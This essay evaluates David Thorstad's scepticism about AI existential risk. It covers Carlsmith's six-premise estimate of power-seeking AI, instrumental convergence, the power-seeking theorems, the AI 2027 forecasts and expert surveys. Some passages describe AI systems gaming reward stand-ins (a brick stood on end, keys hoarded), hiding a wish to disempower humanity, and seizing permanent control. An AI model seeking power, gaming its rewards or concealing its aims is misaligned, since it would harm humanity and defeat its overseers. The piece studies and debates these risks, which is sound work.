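Effective altruists who take Thorstad's advice will need journals willing to consider their subject. Thorstad wrote on the EA Forum that the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected his paper criticising arguments based on power-seeking theorems, mathematical results that people use to argue that many AI systems would tend to seek power. The editor dismissed these arguments as a jumble ranging from "silly napkin-math" to speculative metaphysics, and worried that publishing "a critical takedown of these arguments could lend legitimacy" to their scientific pretensions.

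In the passage Thorstad quotes, the editor criticizes only the paper's targets, not the paper itself. A journal that won't print a refutation of these arguments is unlikely to print the arguments themselves. Effective altruists who submit their work there may learn nothing about their mistakes from a quick rejection, and they may never see the best criticism of their views. An argument's absence from philosophy journals is also weaker evidence against it as a result.

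Thorstad could fairly answer that the editor is the sort of expert whose low opinion effective altruists should take seriously, but they can learn little from a few scornful lines. A referee's detailed report would be much more useful.

Referees can also push authors towards the prevailing view. In a draft of another paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad wrote that under many assumptions the value of reducing existential risk would be "far from astronomical". A referee complained that this was too weak, so he wrote instead that, under many assumptions, short-termist interventions would be more valuable than longtermist ones. This stronger claim may well be right. But while Thorstad worries that the movement's reviewers have an incentive to "toe the party line", here an academic referee got him to sound more hostile to longtermism than he had intended.

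### Paying for expert review

Organisations could hire referees themselves instead of relying on unwilling journals. A 2026 Forum post, *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts and research proposals*, recommended this both for finished drafts and for research plans, when mistakes are easier to fix. Its author gave the example of METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and said it had guessed how long people would take on most of its longer tasks instead of timing them. A commenter pointed out that the author had not published these objections in a peer-reviewed journal either.

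Clara Torres Latorre, a mathematician, supported the general idea but doubted that a good review could be quick or cheap. Journals in her field usually take at least six months to review a paper. She spent 10 to 15 hours on her last review and valued that time at $300 to $500. Another commenter thought $400 to $1,000 was more realistic. Even $1,000 is small compared with the cost of a project that has taken several researchers months.

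Torres Latorre also noticed that a reviewing company the post recommended had no connection with Wiley, the academic publisher the author thought ran it. The author apologised and corrected the post, which had called for expert review. Open comment caught the error only because an experienced referee happened to read the post, whereas an editor can deliberately send a paper to such a person.

Another commenter said that several of the movement's organisations had tried conventional peer review and found it disappointing, partly because it was slow and relevant experts were hard to find. He recalled, with some uncertainty, that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had spent a long time getting one paper into a good journal, and that this had not improved the paper much or brought the institute much prestige. A third commenter expected paid services to do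 a worse job than Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model. The post's author replied with examples of chatbots giving silly answers, but nobody had compared the services with the model on an actual manuscript.

Thorstad asked in the discussion what organisations would do with negative reviews. He said Open Philanthropy used to commission academic reviews of some of its better-known reports, and "there wasn't always action taken" when reviewers were unenthusiastic. He didn't name the reports, so readers can't judge whether the foundation had good reasons to disagree. His remark also weakens his earlier claim that reviewers go easy on a foundation that pays them, since some evidently didn't. A foundation could address his concern by publishing every review with a reply to each criticism, or by letting an outside editor decide whether the report was fit to publish.

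## The AI risk estimates and timelines he disputes

Thorstad was one of the reviewers Open Philanthropy recruited for a report by Joseph Carlsmith, who then worked for the foundation, on whether AI systems might seek power and permanently take it from humanity. Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, while Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Thorstad later returned to the report in Parts 6 to 8 of another blog series, Exaggerating the Risks, and to its central idea in an academic paper.

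### Six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits the argument into six premises. He gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six gives the probability that they are all true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked 21 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, about the same premises.

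| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Versions that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive versions that do | 40% | 0.1% | 58% |
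| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Carlsmith's estimate is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 5.1%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

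Carlsmith's original total is over 200,000 times Thorstad's, and two premises account for most of the gap. Thorstad's figure is 400 times lower for premise 3 and 80 times lower for premise 5, a combined factor of 32,000. He is slightly more confident than Carlsmith that the technology will arrive.

Multiplying the probabilities can mislead if people don't fully imagine that the earlier premises are true when they estimate the later ones. If three premises each look 50% likely, the chance that all three are true is 12.5% if they are independent, but 50% if they must be either all true or all false. Carlsmith warns about this problem. He adds that a long list of premises tends to lower the total, and that AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises were false.

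The forecaster Eli Lifland (2022) makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, objecting that Carlsmith asks what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Asking what must go right for humanity to reach safety would make the risk look larger, since survival might also depend on a long list of conditions. Framing can therefore push an estimate in either direction, but it is unlikely to explain a 200,000-fold difference between the estimates of two people using the same six premises.

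### From wanting power to taking over

Carlsmith's case relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with so many goals that agents with very different aims will seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who use this idea run together three claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would therefore pursue power.
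- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The first claim is easy to accept, but the argument for catastrophe needs the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For the third claim to be true, an AI would have to care so little about anything else that it would accept the loss of humanity's future to get what it wanted.

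Carlsmith and others expect training to produce such systems by accident. Developers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system learns to pursue the stand-in. Thorstad describes a system that was supposed to put a red brick on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red brick's top, so it stood the brick on end. A system can also learn a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere, as when an agent meant to open chests hoarded keys instead.

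Thorstad accepts these examples but thinks they come from systems too simple to be good evidence about advanced AI. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is weak evidence because it shows only that the model can state the right answer, not that it would act on it when something else brings a higher reward. Thorstad notes about a page earlier that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to say so.

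Thorstad is more convincing about the power-seeking theorems. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best known of these in 2021, and its proof works by counting. Suppose an agent can shut down, go left or go right, and values the three outcomes at 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutting down ranks first in only two of the six possible orders, so most possible agents would rather stay on.

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. The same counting method then implies that most agents would choose Dreamland. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If a clever agent would notice that all these states are much the same, then counting states does little to predict what it will do. Thorstad adds that you could swap the values he puts on helping an old lady across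 the street and on robbing her, but his preference for helping isn't a matter of luck. The risk depends on which values training tends to produce, and the theorem doesn't model training.

However, flaws in the arguments for a claim don't make the claim 99.9% likely to be false. Thorstad's three-way distinction also seems more relevant to premise 5 than to premise 3, which is only that unintended power-seeking will be hard to avoid. Someone could accept everything in his paper and still give premise 3 a probability of 20%.

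### Did the reviewers herd?

Twelve reviewers, not counting the superforecasters, let Open Philanthropy publish their overall estimates. From lowest to highest, they were 0.00002%, under 0.001%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 2%, 2%, 3.5%, 9%, 12%, 30%, 65% and over 77%. The median is just under 3%, a little below Carlsmith's original figure.

The reviewers' highest estimate is almost four million times their lowest. Without the two lowest estimates, it is still nearly 200 times the lowest remaining one. They would not disagree this much if they had simply copied a leader. They also did not defer to the person whose report they were reviewing, since several told him that he was far too worried and others that he was not nearly worried enough.

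The foundation chose these people to review a report, though, so they were not a random sample of effective altruists. They included academic philosophers such as Thorstad and David Wallace, as well as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who gave the highest figure. Typical effective altruists who have never worked through the premises may follow one another much more closely. Even among the reviewers, there are small signs of borrowing. Four of the eleven who gave a figure for premise 2 chose exactly Carlsmith's 80%, though they could have anchored on his estimate or just picked a popular round number. Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave 65%, included an argument from "minimal deference to pessimists" among his reasons, so his estimate was not purely an independent impression.

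Widely differing risk estimates can also obscure agreement about what to do. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 2% and someone who puts it at 65% may both decide that AI should be the top priority, and each may have decided this because the other did.

Carlsmith acknowledged in the report that the people he talked to most about these questions were "*heavily* selected for being concerned about them", and that this probably influenced his thinking in ways he found hard to correct.

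Carlsmith's reaction to the superforecasters helps show how much he listens to outsiders. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), he says that their lower overall estimate moved him somewhat but not heavily. He didn't find their written arguments persuasive, was unsure how good they are at long-range questions, and had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was. The third reason is fair only if he had allowed for enough such people. He also concedes that he would have grown more confident if the superforecasters had agreed with him, so consistency required him to become less confident when they didn't.

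Multiplying the superforecasters' median answers gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when asked directly. The two figures don't have to match, because they are built from medians, but a fivefold gap is a reason not to rely too heavily on either.

### AI 2027

Exaggerating the Risks also challenges *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, AI systems kill everyone by mid-2030. The scenario begins with a forecast of when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder". *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defines this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

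They used two methods. One extends the trend in METR's measurements of task length, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The other, "benchmarks and gaps", estimates when AI will master a set of research engineering tests, then adds time for each remaining gap between passing those tests and doing the real job. Thorstad examines this second method in Part 20. They then used their judgement to adjust the results for things the model left out.

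The first method depends heavily on the shape of the curve. One version assumes that each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, the total time for infinitely many doublings is 5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …), which is 5 ÷ 0.1, or 50 months. After a little over four years, the AI can then handle tasks of any length, and it hardly matters whether it starts from tasks of one minute or one hour. Titotal, a pseudonymous critic, objected that there was too little evidence for a curve with such drastic results.

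One defence of the forecast is that some acceleration is plausible. Someone who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month one, whereas going from one minute to two may require several. But this doesn't show that the figure should be 10%. The second method has a similar weakness, because although the test scores are data, the forecasters guessed the sizes of many of the later gaps.

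The authors accepted some of titotal's criticisms and rebuilt the model. They still held that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and they challenged critics to produce a better forecast. The challenge is reasonable, since governments and companies have to plan on some assumption, but that doesn't mean anyone should put much weight on the best model available.

Their dates have since moved in both directions. The Irish Examiner reported in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* that they now thought AI would probably code autonomously in the early 2030s, and that they had set 2034 as their new horizon for superintelligence. Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". Then in 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, announced that he had moved up his median date for a similar milestone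 from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up AI coding. People who only wanted to alarm the public would have had little reason to publish the longer dates.

In December 2026, it was still too early to judge the original forecast for 2027. Infobae (October 2026), in "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...", reported that Anthropic's engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work of its AI instead of writing code line by line. That is much closer to a superhuman coder than most people expected in early 2025. AI was less capable at research. Epoch AI (October 2026), in "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?", gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to invent a training method. The better model achieved 15% of the gain from a method that humans had recently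 found.

Titotal's criticisms of the model remain good even if its date turns out to be nearly right. But anyone who dismissed 2027 altogether because of the model's flaws made a worse mistake than the ones in the model.

### Extraordinary claims and 1% chances

Thorstad's maxim is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Whether Carlsmith's third premise counts as extraordinary depends on the starting probability, which is in dispute. To move from Thorstad's 0.1% to Carlsmith's 40%, a person would need evidence about 670 times as likely if the premise were true as if it were false. Someone who started at 20% would need a ratio of less than three to reach 40%.

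Some uses of the nontrivial probability gambit depend on enormous numbers. In Part 10 of *Epistemics*, Thorstad quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who considers an estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people. If this estimate has a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number of people is 10⁴⁸, and reducing extinction risk by one part in 10²⁰ would be worth 10²⁸ lives.

Thorstad thinks longtermists might be able to do this once, but not a dozen times. Twelve further assumptions with a 1% chance each would cut 10²⁸ lives to 10,000. Eight would bring the probability down to 10⁻¹⁶, and the philosopher Bradley Monton would ignore any possibility below 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Thorstad believes the assumptions do accumulate. The most valuable versions of the time of perils hypothesis, for example, require risk to drop by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries and then stay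 low for a million years or more.

The Forum copy of the post drew 24 comments. Yetter-Chappell complained that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used 1% to illustrate how expected value works, not to convince anyone who thought the true figure was negligible. He also said Thorstad had called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" in an academic paper as though that were enough to undermine the case for longtermism, which he argued it isn't if the stakes are high enough.

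Another commenter thought that both philosophers understood expected value and that their disagreement was about whether the hypothesis deserves a very low credence. He was inclined to side with Yetter-Chappell if "very low" meant below about 1 in 10,000. The commenter seems right about where the two disagree. Yetter-Chappell is correct about the paper's wording, and in the blog post Thorstad makes the stronger claim that his argument needed. Thorstad still gives no figure for the hypothesis itself, so readers can't tell how far apart the two men are.

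*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* offers an "ultra-minimal" argument about AI that doesn't depend on a time of perils or on 10⁵² future people. It holds that reasonable people should allow at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence within five years and should not neglect a credible danger that humanity would lose control or die out. A 5% risk of a catastrophe that killed all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive would mean 400 million expected deaths, while Thorstad's one in five million would mean 1,600. His objections to longtermism do little to settle which estimate of the risk is closer to the truth, so for anyone who cares mainly about people alive today, his case depends on the low probabilities he gives Carlsmith's premises.

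### Experts outside the movement

Worry about AI isn't rare among AI researchers outside effective altruism, as Thorstad acknowledges at the start of his 2026 paper. It should be if it were mainly a product of effective altruists trusting one another. He names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the pioneers who have expressed serious concern, and says that many researchers show sympathy for such claims in surveys. Hinton and Bengio became prominent for their work on neural networks long before they became known for warning about them, so it is hard to attribute their views to the influence of the movement's celebrities.

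In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest of these surveys, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the question's wording, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may have been keener to answer. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, also has ties to effective altruism, though most respondents do not.

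Severin Field's 2025 survey was much smaller, with 111 AI experts. It found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though someone who thinks a catastrophe is only 1% likely could accept that. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that Thorstad attacks, so most of the experts can't have got their concern from it, at least under that name. But their unfamiliarity with the argument also makes them poor judges of whether it works, which matters because Thorstad would like effective altruists to defer more to academic experts.

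So the concern does not depend on this community, although the very high estimates may. A median of 5% is close to Carlsmith's first figure and far below Soares's, but it is proportionally even further above Thorstad's.

### The record on progress

Another challenge to Thorstad's scepticism is that AI has advanced faster than most people predicted. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within the movement, but anyone can check scores like these.

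Superforecasters had made the same mistake before. In 2022 their median forecast for when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and an AI did so in 2025. This is a good reason to discount their timelines and those of anyone who relied on them.

It is a weaker reason to discount the superforecasters' view of catastrophe. They were more confident than Carlsmith in the first premise of his argument. If everyone now raised the probability of that premise to 100% and changed nothing else, Carlsmith's original overall estimate would go from 5% to about 8%, the superforecasters' from 1% to 1.25%, and Thorstad's from one in five million to roughly one in four million. The superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith about what powerful systems will do and whether people will be able to stop them, and a score on a mathematics test is weak evidence about either.

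The Forecasting Research Institute found something similar when it brought worried and sceptical forecasters together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports that progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux, meaning that learning about it would do little to close the gap between the groups. The worried group's main cruxes concerned alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. The sceptics said they would learn more from demonstrations of harmful power-seeking and the development of lethal technologies.

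Faster progress can still raise the risk indirectly. When Carlsmith gave his third premise only 40%, he noted that 50 years was a long time to learn how to control the objectives of AI systems. If the systems he describes arrive in five years instead, researchers will have a tenth of that time.
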